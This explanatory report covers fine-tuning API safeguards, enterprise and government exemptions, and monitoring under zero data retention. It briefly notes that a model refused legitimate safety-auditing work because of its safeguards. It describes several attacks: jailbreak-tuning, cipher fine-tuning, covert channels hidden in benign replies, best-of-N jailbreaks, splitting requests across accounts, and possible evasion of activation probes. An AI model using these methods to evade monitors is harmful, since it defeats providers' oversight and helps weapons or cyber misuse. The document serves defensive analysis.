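*Jailbreak-Tuning* recommends that companies treat releasing a fine-tunable model as releasing its "evil twin", a model that is equally capable and can be used for any malicious purpose within its abilities. This is a sensible assumption when a company decides whether a model is safe enough to offer for fine-tuning.

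Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning APIs bring closed models much closer to open ones in risk. That seems right for refusals, but the comparison is less accurate once the fine-tuned copy is in use, because the provider of a closed model still holds the weights. It can keep its classifiers on, and it can switch the copy off, which nobody can do with an open model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI also records which organisation ran a training job. These advantages help only if the provider uses them, and special data terms or an exemption may remove some of them for a particular customer.

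The published results provide much less evidence about how dangerous a retrained frontier model would be. A model that agrees to help with a weapon may still give an answer that is wrong or no better than a textbook. GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak for the loss of its refusals to matter much in the most serious fields. The same loss would be far worse in a model that can help novices through a long technical project.

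Success rates on newer models are also hard to predict from these results. *Jailbreak-Tuning* found that more recent models seemed more vulnerable to its attacks. Li and colleagues tested open models and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size, and that some attacks that edit weights directly no longer worked on modern models. Customers can't edit weights directly through a fine-tuning API, so the *Jailbreak-Tuning* finding is more relevant to them, but the models it covers are now more than a year old.

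The strongest models are currently largely unavailable for fine-tuning. These providers do not list the GPT-6 family, Gemini 4 or the current Claude models as options, though a company could make private arrangements. A fine-tuning customer who wants to misuse one of these models would need another route, such as a jailbreak or an exemption.

This protection will shrink if providers keep opening newer models to retraining. Smaller, cheaper models now have abilities that only the largest ones had a year or two ago, and companies most want to customise these smaller models. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the important questions are whether a copy without refusals would give an attacker significant help, and whether Google's other safeguards would detect the misuse. Google could answer both by testing retrained copies and publishing the results.

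## How do providers screen fine-tuning jobs, and how well does it work?

Providers can filter the data a customer uploads, train in a way that preserves refusals, test the finished model, monitor it in use, and limit who may fine-tune. These checks stop careless attackers, but skilled ones often get past them. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent inspect jobs they had run through OpenAI's service. The agent caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

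A customer posted the log of one fine-tuning job on OpenAI's forum, under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds, trained the model in 47 minutes and then began testing it against its policies. The test hit an internal error and the job failed.

### Filtering the uploaded data

OpenAI and Microsoft both run classifiers over the training file and reject it if they find too much harmful content. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails at this stage. The filter is cheap to run and stops someone who simply uploads a list of bomb-making questions with answers.

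But the filter judges each example separately, so it misses harm that comes from the combination. Egler and colleagues ran the data from eight known attacks through OpenAI's moderation filter, and it flagged nothing in most of the files. One file contained ten adversarial examples hidden among 990 ordinary ones. The filter flagged some of the ordinary examples, including a harmless passage about the fear of death, but none of the adversarial ones.

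The filter also blocks honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a clean dataset as unsafe without saying what triggered the block. A few complaints can't show how common this is. OpenAI has a reason not to explain its rejections, because an explanation that helped this customer fix the file would also help an attacker get past the filter.

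### Training methods that preserve refusals

A provider could instead accept the data and limit the damage it does. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes methods for hardening a model before customers get it, changing the training job, and repairing the model afterwards, for instance by removing the parameters that contribute most to harmful behaviour.

One way to change the job is to give suspicious examples less influence. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over all the examples. A weighted version minimises

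L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

where ℓ is the loss on each example and w is its weight. If the provider's system thinks an example is harmful, it sets the weight near zero, and the example barely changes the model. *Antibody* (2026) also tries to weaken the influence of harmful examples. It assumes that the customer's file mixes benign and harmful data, which is reasonable for many attacks. If every example looks benign, though, a method that relies on spotting harmful ones has nothing to suppress.

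Hardening the model in advance avoids this problem because the provider doesn't need to identify the bad examples, but the protection may wear off. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) surveyed 15 recent defences and tested six of them on four open-weight models by continuing the same harmful training for three passes through the data. The resistance faded in most cases, though one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got past two such defences without any fine-tuning.

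A newer defence called PATCHER does better on this test. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes training the model against strong simulated attacks, and reports that this made it harder to break by training for more steps on a fixed set of harmful data. PATCHER's developers also tried attacks adapted to the defence, with different training settings and loss functions. Outside researchers might still find attacks the developers missed, as happened with earlier defences.

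These results come from open models. A provider of a closed model is in a better position because it runs the training and can cap its length. It would have to apply the cap across jobs, since OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they have already fine-tuned. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention any of these protective methods, so it is unclear whether the company applies them to customers' jobs.

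Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks at another stage, so a provider can't rely on one good training method in place of other checks.

### Auditing the finished model

After training, the provider can test the new model with harmful questions. OpenAI's test covers 13 categories, and the company tells the customer which ones a blocked model failed. In 2025, Microsoft described simulating conversations with the model and checking them for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Neither list has a separate category for biological weapons or hacking, although OpenAI's category for illicit acts could cover both.

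An audit like this covers only the model's answers to questions the provider chose, so it can miss a model that behaves well until a user includes a secret phrase or writes in a code. Egler and colleagues found that several of their malicious models looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful questions, and proved badly compromised only when the questioner used the method the attacker had trained in.

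The scores can also be unstable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed OpenAI's audit although an earlier one trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. OpenAI replied that it had rolled out an update to prevent this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) studied this more systematically with 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed. If such details change the score, a borderline model may pass or fail by chance.

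Egler and colleagues tried to fix the main weakness by giving the auditor more information and tools. Their agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a set of 330 harmful prompts and write code. For example, if it noticed in the data that the customer was teaching the model a cipher, it could write a harmful question in that cipher and check whether the fine-tuned model answered. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

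The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each 20 times. With false alarms held to 1%, the agent flagged 1.4% of audits of malicious jobs when it could only question the models, 23.1% when it could only read the data, and 56.2% when it had all its tools. It caught each of the eight attacks in at least some audits. The hardest to catch was a dataset of number sequences generated by a misaligned model, because the text contained almost no clues.

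The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless jobs. Even if the audits were fully independent, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, and five datasets can't represent the variety of honest customers.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, someone who made three attempts would have an 82% chance of getting at least one through. A provider could reduce that chance by checking an account's next job more closely after rejecting one.

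Auditing is cheap. A basic audit cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job, though the full set of tools costs more. When the researchers had another agent review ten basic audits and investigate further, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single basic audit. The auditor used Claude Sonnet 4, and today's much stronger models would probably do better. The researchers couldn't use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its ASL-3 safeguards made it refuse to work with the relevant material, so auditing agents may need exemptions from such safeguards.

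### Monitoring the model in use

After a model passes its audit, the provider can still monitor the requests people send it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay an answer while it runs extra checks, and may block an individual user in serious cases. This helps when the misuse comes from a customer's own users. OpenAI also says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but this could refer to the audit described above, so it's unclear whether every fine-tuned model gets the same live monitoring as the original.

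*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., August 2025) introduced the best public test of such monitoring, the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR). In its threat model, the attacker can upload any dataset and choose settings such as the learning rate. The provider can screen the data, change the training or monitor the model in use, but has to keep the service useful for legitimate customers. The benchmark therefore scores a defence on how much harmful use it detects and how often it wrongly flags harmless use.

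The attacks in CIFR teach a model a code and then teach it to answer harmful questions in that code. The model then answers encoded questions that it would refuse in English, and a filter looking for dangerous words finds none. The benchmark has seven such attacks, using several families of codes. The researchers also fine-tuned models on the harmless tasks of general question answering, protein science and imitating a stronger model. They asked these models harmful questions too, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

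Youstra and colleagues compared four monitors on a fine-tuned version of the open model Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows the share of harmful coded requests that each monitor detected. Two of the codes, StartSpeak and EndSpeak, hide a message in lines of ordinary-looking poetry.

| Monitor | Five codes that look like codes | StartSpeak | EndSpeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
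| A separate Claude Sonnet model | 100% | 45.8% | 80.7% |
| The fine-tuned model judging itself | 99.7–99.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Probe on internal activations | 96.8–100% | 100% | 99.3% |

The probe was the most reliable. A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works out a reply. The researchers took the list h from one of the model's middle layers at the end of the request and trained a simple classifier on it. In its usual form, such a classifier calculates

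p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. The provider can reject a request if p is high and send it for review if p is in the middle. The probe probably works because the model has to decode a message to answer it, so its internal state can reveal a harmful meaning that the text hides. It also needs very little extra computing power.

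Probes detected 99.4% of the coded requests on average across the seven attacks, and 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of requests in ciphers that were not in their training data. Probes trained only on plain text did poorly at detecting harmful requests in code, but adding one family of ciphers to the training data made them far better. Probes might also do poorly on a new type of attack until the provider has examples of it.

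The researchers also did not test the probe against attackers who know about it and try to evade it. The attacker's data changes the model whose activations the probe reads, so an attacker might be able to train the model to produce activations that look harmless to the probe. The researchers also found that they could identify harmful requests from at least 100 independent patterns in the activations, so one probe could miss patterns that another would catch. Running a probe together with a separate model would help, as the Claude model caught every request written in the code on which the probe performed worst.

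The experiment used only one model. Smaller models were too poor at reasoning in cipher for these attacks to work, and the researchers had to drop two stronger ciphers because Llama could not write harmful answers in them. More capable models may learn ciphers that Llama could not, so screening could get harder.

The detection rate above 99% is also measured per request, not per customer. On the harmless fine-tuned models, the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time, but at a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a company sending 10,000 harmless requests a day would still get 40 wrong flags. A provider would do better to count flags for each account than to act on each flag.

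Any monitor that examines requests one at a time has a more basic limit. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to convey forbidden information through small variations in harmless replies. The same reply might be innocent for one customer and carry a hidden answer for another, so a monitor that sees only that exchange must flag both or neither. Better classifiers can't solve this, because the individual exchange doesn't contain the evidence.

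GPT-4o retrained in this way correctly answered 98.4% of a set of multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives. The researchers then added two monitors of their own, one for policy violations and one for suspicious behaviour. The better of their two attacks still scored 96.7%, while two older cipher attacks fell to 16.4% and 34.4%.

These scores overstate the practical danger. Choosing one of four answers conveys at most two bits of information, so extracting a long technical protocol would take many exchanges. Davies and colleagues don't consider this the most practical attack today. It matters more as a warning against relying on a single type of check. A provider could look for patterns across a customer's whole dataset or months of its traffic, but this is expensive, can raise false alarms, and requires keeping the records.

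### Limits on who may fine-tune

The simplest defence is to offer fine-tuning to fewer people. A provider can then consider who the customer is and how the account has behaved, which it cannot learn by filtering the training data. However, identity checks do not catch stolen keys or honest companies whose ordinary data weakens the model's refusals.

OpenAI recently limited new fine-tuning jobs based on an organisation's past use. This keeps out newcomers, including malicious ones, but an attacker who was already active could keep access. An invitation-only service, like Microsoft's for GPT-5, gives the provider more control.

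Limiting access also makes the other checks easier to run. With 1,000 jobs from known customers, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms, and a provider could investigate each one properly.

### Why most flagged jobs may be innocent

When malicious jobs are rare, even a very accurate check can flag mostly innocent customers. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are malicious, and its screening catches 99% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 honest ones. It will flag 99 malicious jobs and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged jobs will be malicious.

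The table compares this with a check as good as Egler and colleagues' full auditor and with one that raises a tenth as many false alarms.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attackers caught | Attackers missed | Honest jobs flagged | Share of flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| 56.2% | 1% | 56 | 44 | 999 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1 | 100 | 50% |

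Providers don't publish how many fine-tuning jobs are malicious, and the reliability of a flag depends heavily on that number. If it were only ten in 100,000, about 1% of the jobs flagged by the first check would be malicious.

A large company could manage this many flags. At an hour each, one person could review all 1,098 in about 27 working weeks. The harder problem is that reviewers would clear ten innocent jobs for every malicious one they found, and the malicious ones might contain nothing obviously wrong. Reviewers who expect every flag to be a false alarm may start to approve jobs too quickly. They would need to see the audit's evidence, such as a harmful answer from the new model, as well as its score.

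If the provider blocked every flagged job automatically, it would turn away about ten honest customers for each attacker. That might be worth it for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not for one that sorts customer emails. A provider could turn away fewer honest customers by running a second, more expensive audit on flagged jobs and letting customers appeal.

Some of these "false" alarms would also be useful. One of Egler and colleagues' harmless jobs trained a model on Kashmiri text, and the model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. In such a case, the customer has done nothing wrong, but the provider still has reason to fix the model before releasing it.

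## Which safeguards can enterprise, cloud and government customers change?

Business customers can loosen the filters around a model and limit the provider's records of their conversations, sometimes without asking anyone. Any Microsoft Azure customer can turn off the jailbreak filter. Google Cloud customers with a master agreement are exempt from prompt logging on most of Google's own models. The rules are stricter for Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models. Governments can negotiate more, including exceptions to a developer's usage policy, and there is little public information about how that use is supervised.

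### Content filters on Azure

Microsoft applies its own filters to the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes classifiers that detect violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm in prompts and answers, and rate its severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default, Azure blocks medium- and high-severity content. Any customer can change this so that Azure blocks only high-severity content, but customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or have it label content without blocking it.

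The main reason to let customers change safeguards is false positives. A hospital that summarises psychiatric notes will send a model a lot of text about self-harm, and a newspaper covering a war will send descriptions of violence. The default filters could make the model useless to both.

Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that are managed by its account teams or belong to an eligible programme. It mentions further requirements but does not list them. It has also said customers cannot currently become managed. This keeps out attackers who set up a company just to apply, but also unmanaged small firms with a good reason to apply. Microsoft knows the companies it manages, but managed status doesn't mean anyone has checked what each employee will ask the model.

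Like Microsoft's audit of fine-tuned models, these filters have no category for biological weapons or hacking, although the violence filter might catch some requests about weapons. Attackers in those fields would probably gain more from turning off Prompt Shields, a filter that looks for jailbreak attempts. It is on by default, but any customer can turn it off without approval. The model can still refuse, but this filter would no longer block repeated jailbreak attempts.

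A customer can also name a filter configuration in a request, which overrides the normal setting for that request. If a company creates a looser configuration for one team, other people with access to the same Azure resource may be able to use it too.

On Azure, Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time for both base and fine-tuned models, using the thresholds the customer has set. A fine-tuned model that no longer refuses harmful requests therefore still has some filtering, unless the customer has loosened the filters too.

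### Abuse monitoring on Azure

Microsoft monitors for abuse separately from its content filters, looking for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a customer is breaking its terms. When it finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, normally by an AI model and, where necessary, by its own staff. Staff can see only material that the system has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern.

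Some customers don't want Microsoft employees to read confidential material, such as medical records or legal advice, so managed customers can apply for modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing their prompts for review and no person looks at them. Automated systems may still review requests as they pass through. If these systems detect severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the account, or ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of further restrictions. Some advanced models have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off.

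### Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock

On Google Cloud, a customer's privileges depend partly on its contract. Google uses automated classifiers to detect abuse of its generative AI services. If they detect something suspicious from a customer on the standard online terms, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days and have employees assess them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Google does not describe any check on their intended use before granting the exemption, and it is unclear whether the classifiers still examine their traffic. In August, Google also let other customers apply for an exemption, but its current rules for these services no longer mention that option.

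Google has separate rules for a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon. Google may log all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but the logs stay in the customer's environment. Google can analyse them automatically, but its staff do not review them if the customer has a master agreement. Such a customer therefore gets less human oversight on this model, whose name suggests looser cyber limits, than a customer on standard terms gets on an ordinary Gemini model.

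Google keeps logs of every prompt and response for up to 30 days when customers use Claude Fable, Claude Mythos or OpenAI's GPT Astra. It can exempt a project only if the model's developer offers an exemption and approves the customer. A company with a master agreement could have its conversations logged when it uses Claude Fable, but not when it uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it can also fine-tune.

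Amazon lets Bedrock customers choose a data retention setting. AWS's *Data retention* lists several modes, from "none", under which Amazon stores nothing, to modes that permit human review. A model can have a minimum setting, and Amazon blocks requests from customers whose setting is below it. Claude Opus 4.8 has no minimum, and Amazon keeps no prompts for it whatever the customer chooses. To use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, customers must let Amazon keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and let its staff review them.

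According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, only traffic that a classifier flags is stored for most OpenAI models, and eligible customers can request an exemption from this storage. An attacker who wants to leave no records on Bedrock therefore has an incentive to choose an older model, where the remaining obstacles are the model's refusals, any real-time classifier and Amazon's automated checks.

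### When a model runs on another company's cloud

A model developer may not be able to see how people use its model through another company's cloud. Whether it can depends on both the model and the cloud, as the table shows.

| Model and platform | Who monitors stored or flagged content | Does the developer receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | No |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | No |
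| Claude Fable 5 on Azure | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google and Anthropic | Yes, and customers must agree to this |
| Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | No |

On Azure, Microsoft hosts the OpenAI models itself and does not share customers' prompts with OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot check them for misuse. Anthropic runs Claude itself, even though customers buy it through their Azure accounts. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's trust and safety staff. Microsoft classes Anthropic's models as non-Microsoft products and has not evaluated them.

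Some customers object to the developer's involvement. InfoQ quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow the use of Anthropic's models through Azure because of where the data may go. This is one person's account, but it shows why a cloud company might prefer to keep the data rather than share it with the developer.

In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) described a rule that sent customers' prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. Amazon now keeps and reviews the data itself and does not share it with any model developer.

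This protects customers' confidentiality, but it also divides the evidence of misuse. If an attacker spread dozens of questions about a biological weapon over Claude accounts on Amazon, Azure and Anthropic's own service, Amazon would hold some of the questions and Anthropic the rest, and neither set might look serious on its own. The two companies could share warnings without sharing whole conversations, but their public documentation does not make clear whether they do.

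Anthropic did not publish its 2025 account of how it protects models on other companies' clouds, but its *Covered Models* now describes some of those protections. Anthropic applies the same retention rules on every platform for its most capable models, including Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Some eligible customers can temporarily use Claude Fable with zero data retention, but Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on all their traffic. The company thus publicly commits to keeping classifiers on across clouds, but it doesn't say who at each cloud company responds to a flag, or how quickly.

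### When the end user is someone else's customer

When a cloud customer builds a product for other people, the cloud company and the model's developer mostly rely on contracts to control how those people use the model. AWS holds customers responsible for what their end users type. If it detects a possible violation, it may email the account holder for information and can suspend access if nobody replies. Microsoft also makes customers responsible for taking appropriate measures to follow its rules.

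A developer might learn little about these users. Anthropic's older terms for Google Cloud (Anthropic, 2024) required customers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their users followed Anthropic's policy, and to help Anthropic verify their identity and use of the service. Anthropic received information about the volume of usage but not its content.

These duties are useful when the company in the middle is honest and well run. It knows its users, can close a single user's account, and has reason to cooperate because a suspension would cut off all its users. The duties offer much less protection when the company is careless or complicit. Unless the company passes on an identifier for each user, the cloud provider cannot easily tell whether 50 suspicious requests came from one person or 50.

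Product companies can also pass a privilege on to their customers. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer eligible business customers zero data retention on its most capable models, under terms it agrees with the product company. How well anyone checks those customers depends on terms that outsiders can't see.

A developer's usage policy may not carry over to a cloud partner either. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reports that the Pentagon experimented with OpenAI's models through Azure in 2023, while OpenAI banned military use. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year, under Microsoft's own terms. The Pentagon used a seller with different rules, so it did not need to deceive anyone.

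### Exceptions for governments

Governments need exceptions partly because companies' rules for the public forbid some work that governments do lawfully. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives the example of consumer ChatGPT declining to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Most people would want it to decline, but an air force might want the help.

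Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says the company can agree on different restrictions with certain government customers, based on their public mission and legal authority, if it judges the contract's restrictions and the safeguards to be adequate. Anthropic had previously announced such exceptions for selected agencies. An ordinary government purchase doesn't include one. Under Anthropic's terms for agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft, the usage policy still applies, and the agency must help verify its identity and use if Anthropic asks.

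*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in 2026 the Pentagon sought broader rights to use AI for "all lawful uses", which would prevent a company from adding its own restrictions. Anthropic said its deal to expand into classified networks collapsed because the Pentagon would not accept contractual bans on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Trump administration then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge overturned the designation in August.

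OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on February 27. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), the military may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, with some limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI says it keeps control of its safeguards, runs and updates its own classifiers, and involves its own security-cleared staff. It also says that it is not supplying models with "guardrails off", and that other AI companies have reduced their guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. Claude Gov, which needs no real-time classifier, partly fits that description.

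### Did the Pentagon get a model that refuses less?

A contract document that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI would deliver, and defines them as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not include it. The Pentagon also said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

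The evidence conflicts on whether the document is the final contract. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final one. The February 27 agreement has a section with the same Mission Models heading, but the government redacted the section's text.

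The Pentagon probably wanted such a model, but whether it got one is unknown. OpenAI's denial is about the contract's wording, and a company could supply a model that rarely refuses without a contract requiring it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". That reading goes further than the wording, because OpenAI could reduce a model's refusals and still run classifiers around it.

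### Who watches government users

The argument over "all lawful uses" is about what a government may order. Misuse by an individual official, or by someone using an official's account, is a separate risk that depends on who would notice the misuse.

On some government systems, the customer does much of the monitoring for misuse. In July 2025, Microsoft said that not all of its abuse monitoring features were enabled for OpenAI models in Azure Government, its cloud for US agencies, and that agencies were responsible for taking reasonable measures to detect misuse. Content filters stayed on by default, and agencies could apply to change them. This guidance covered Azure Government's regions in Arizona and Virginia, but not Microsoft's separate Secret and Top Secret clouds. US authorities had approved the same service for those clouds earlier that year, according to Microsoft (2025).

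A government agency may be well placed to monitor its staff for AI misuse, because it can combine records of AI use with its own security logs and can question or discipline staff. But it may have reasons to overlook misuse that serves its own goals, and the model's developer may be unable to check whether it does.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic went to the defence software company Palantir with questions about its model after the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro (Ma, 2026). Michael was on the other side of the dispute with Anthropic, so his account may be one-sided. If it is accurate, Anthropic apparently had to ask because it could not answer those questions from its own records.

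## What can a provider still detect when it keeps no customer data?

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider can still block a dangerous request as it arrives. But it can't compare past conversations, so it can miss an attack in which every request looks harmless. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each built a system to detect such attacks. Customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, the provider's software searches them for patterns, and the customer's staff investigate the alerts. This should help against a stolen key or a rogue employee, but it helps much less when the customer is the attacker.

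### What remains under ZDR

Real-time classifiers still work under ZDR because they don't need stored conversations, and the provider can keep their results. Anthropic retains these results for ZDR customers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI excludes ZDR customers' prompts and answers from its abuse-monitoring logs, but those logs can also hold classifier results, so it probably keeps these too. A provider might therefore know that an account sent 4,000 requests on Tuesday and that a classifier flagged 30 of them, without having the text of any request.

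OpenAI makes a few exceptions to ZDR. It keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. ZDR also does not cover fine-tuning jobs, so OpenAI may store their data until the customer deletes it. Someone who retrains a model on harmful examples may therefore leave a record for a time. But requests to the finished model appear to go through services that qualify for ZDR.

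### What a check on single requests misses

One way to avoid detection is to split a task into parts that each look innocent. Axios quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Students and system administrators often ask both questions, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

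A simplified calculation shows how much a provider gains by reading them together. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each question in a series is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. Each question then doubles the odds that the user is an attacker:

odds after n questions = (1 / 9,999) × 2ⁿ

After one question the chance is 0.02%, which no provider would act on. It rises to about 9% after ten questions and 77% after 15. If a classifier judges each question separately, its estimate never exceeds 0.02%, however many questions arrive.

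Real monitoring would do worse, because the questions in a series are related and each adds less evidence than the formula assumes. A professional hired to test a company's defences may ask the same 15 questions as a burglar. The monitor would flag both, and someone would still have to find out which one had permission.

A second pattern is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a blocked prompt until one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, 300 of them give a 95% chance of at least one success. At that rate, the attacker would fail an average of 99 times before the first success. If a classifier blocks those attempts, a provider that keeps only classifier results could notice the attack by counting blocks on each account. It might miss the attack if the model itself refuses the requests and no classifier flags them.

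Using several accounts makes both attacks harder to detect. Spread over 50 accounts, 99 failures come to about two each, and an honest customer could trigger two blocks by accident. To connect the accounts, the provider would have to compare their prompts and see that they are versions of the same request. AI agents can also divide the work among themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September, where an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

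### How the 2026 dispute unfolded

Anthropic first responded by storing the conversations itself. From June 9, 2026, it required 30 days of retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of what the company hoped to find. Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged something, and a log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access.

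The rule mainly affected businesses with ZDR, because Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. These businesses had to turn retention on for part of their operations or do without the new models. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, many declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed the questions.

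Most of the objections were practical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a company in a regulated industry would have to notify its customers and rework contracts if it added Anthropic as a holder of its data. Stored data can also end up in court. In The New York Times' copyright suit, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this did not affect ZDR customers because it had never had their data.

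Anthropic had predicted in its August Risk Report that businesses used to zero data retention (ZDR) would dislike the rule. It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to look for misuse across conversations while still offering zero data retention on its most capable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. Microsoft and Databricks were reportedly among the first testers.

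Anthropic changed course within two weeks, announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1. It had developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

That interim arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim in the Risk Report that retention was essential. EFS did not reach public beta until late November, about 12 weeks after the announcement. In the meantime, eligible customers could use some of Anthropic's strongest models with real-time classifiers running, but Anthropic had no stored conversations to compare. It may have judged the risk from these customers to be low. It had also learned that it can lose customers by requiring a safeguard they refuse to accept.

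Both systems are now available to some customers. OpenAI began rolling out PSP in phases on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyer's guide from the consultancy Convective. EFS works on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry support is planned.

### How the two systems work

Convective describes how PSP handles a ZDR customer's traffic:

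1. A safety classifier refers an exchange for closer examination, or a sampling rule picks it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index showing where each record is, but no copy of it.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges.
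5. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

With EFS, the customer can also keep prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can collect. The case contains no prompts or answers, but the team can look up the conversations in its own storage.

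The table compares these designs with Anthropic's original rule.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | EFS | ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations sit | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's cloud storage, if it chooses | Customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the encryption keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, though eligible customers can add their own | Customer, if it chooses | Customer can add its own |
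| Which conversations the software can compare | All from the past 30 days | A rolling window of unstated length | Those a classifier refers or a rule samples |
| Who reads flagged conversations | Approved staff at Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |
| What the developer learns | Flagged content, except from Amazon Bedrock | Unclear | Category and severity |

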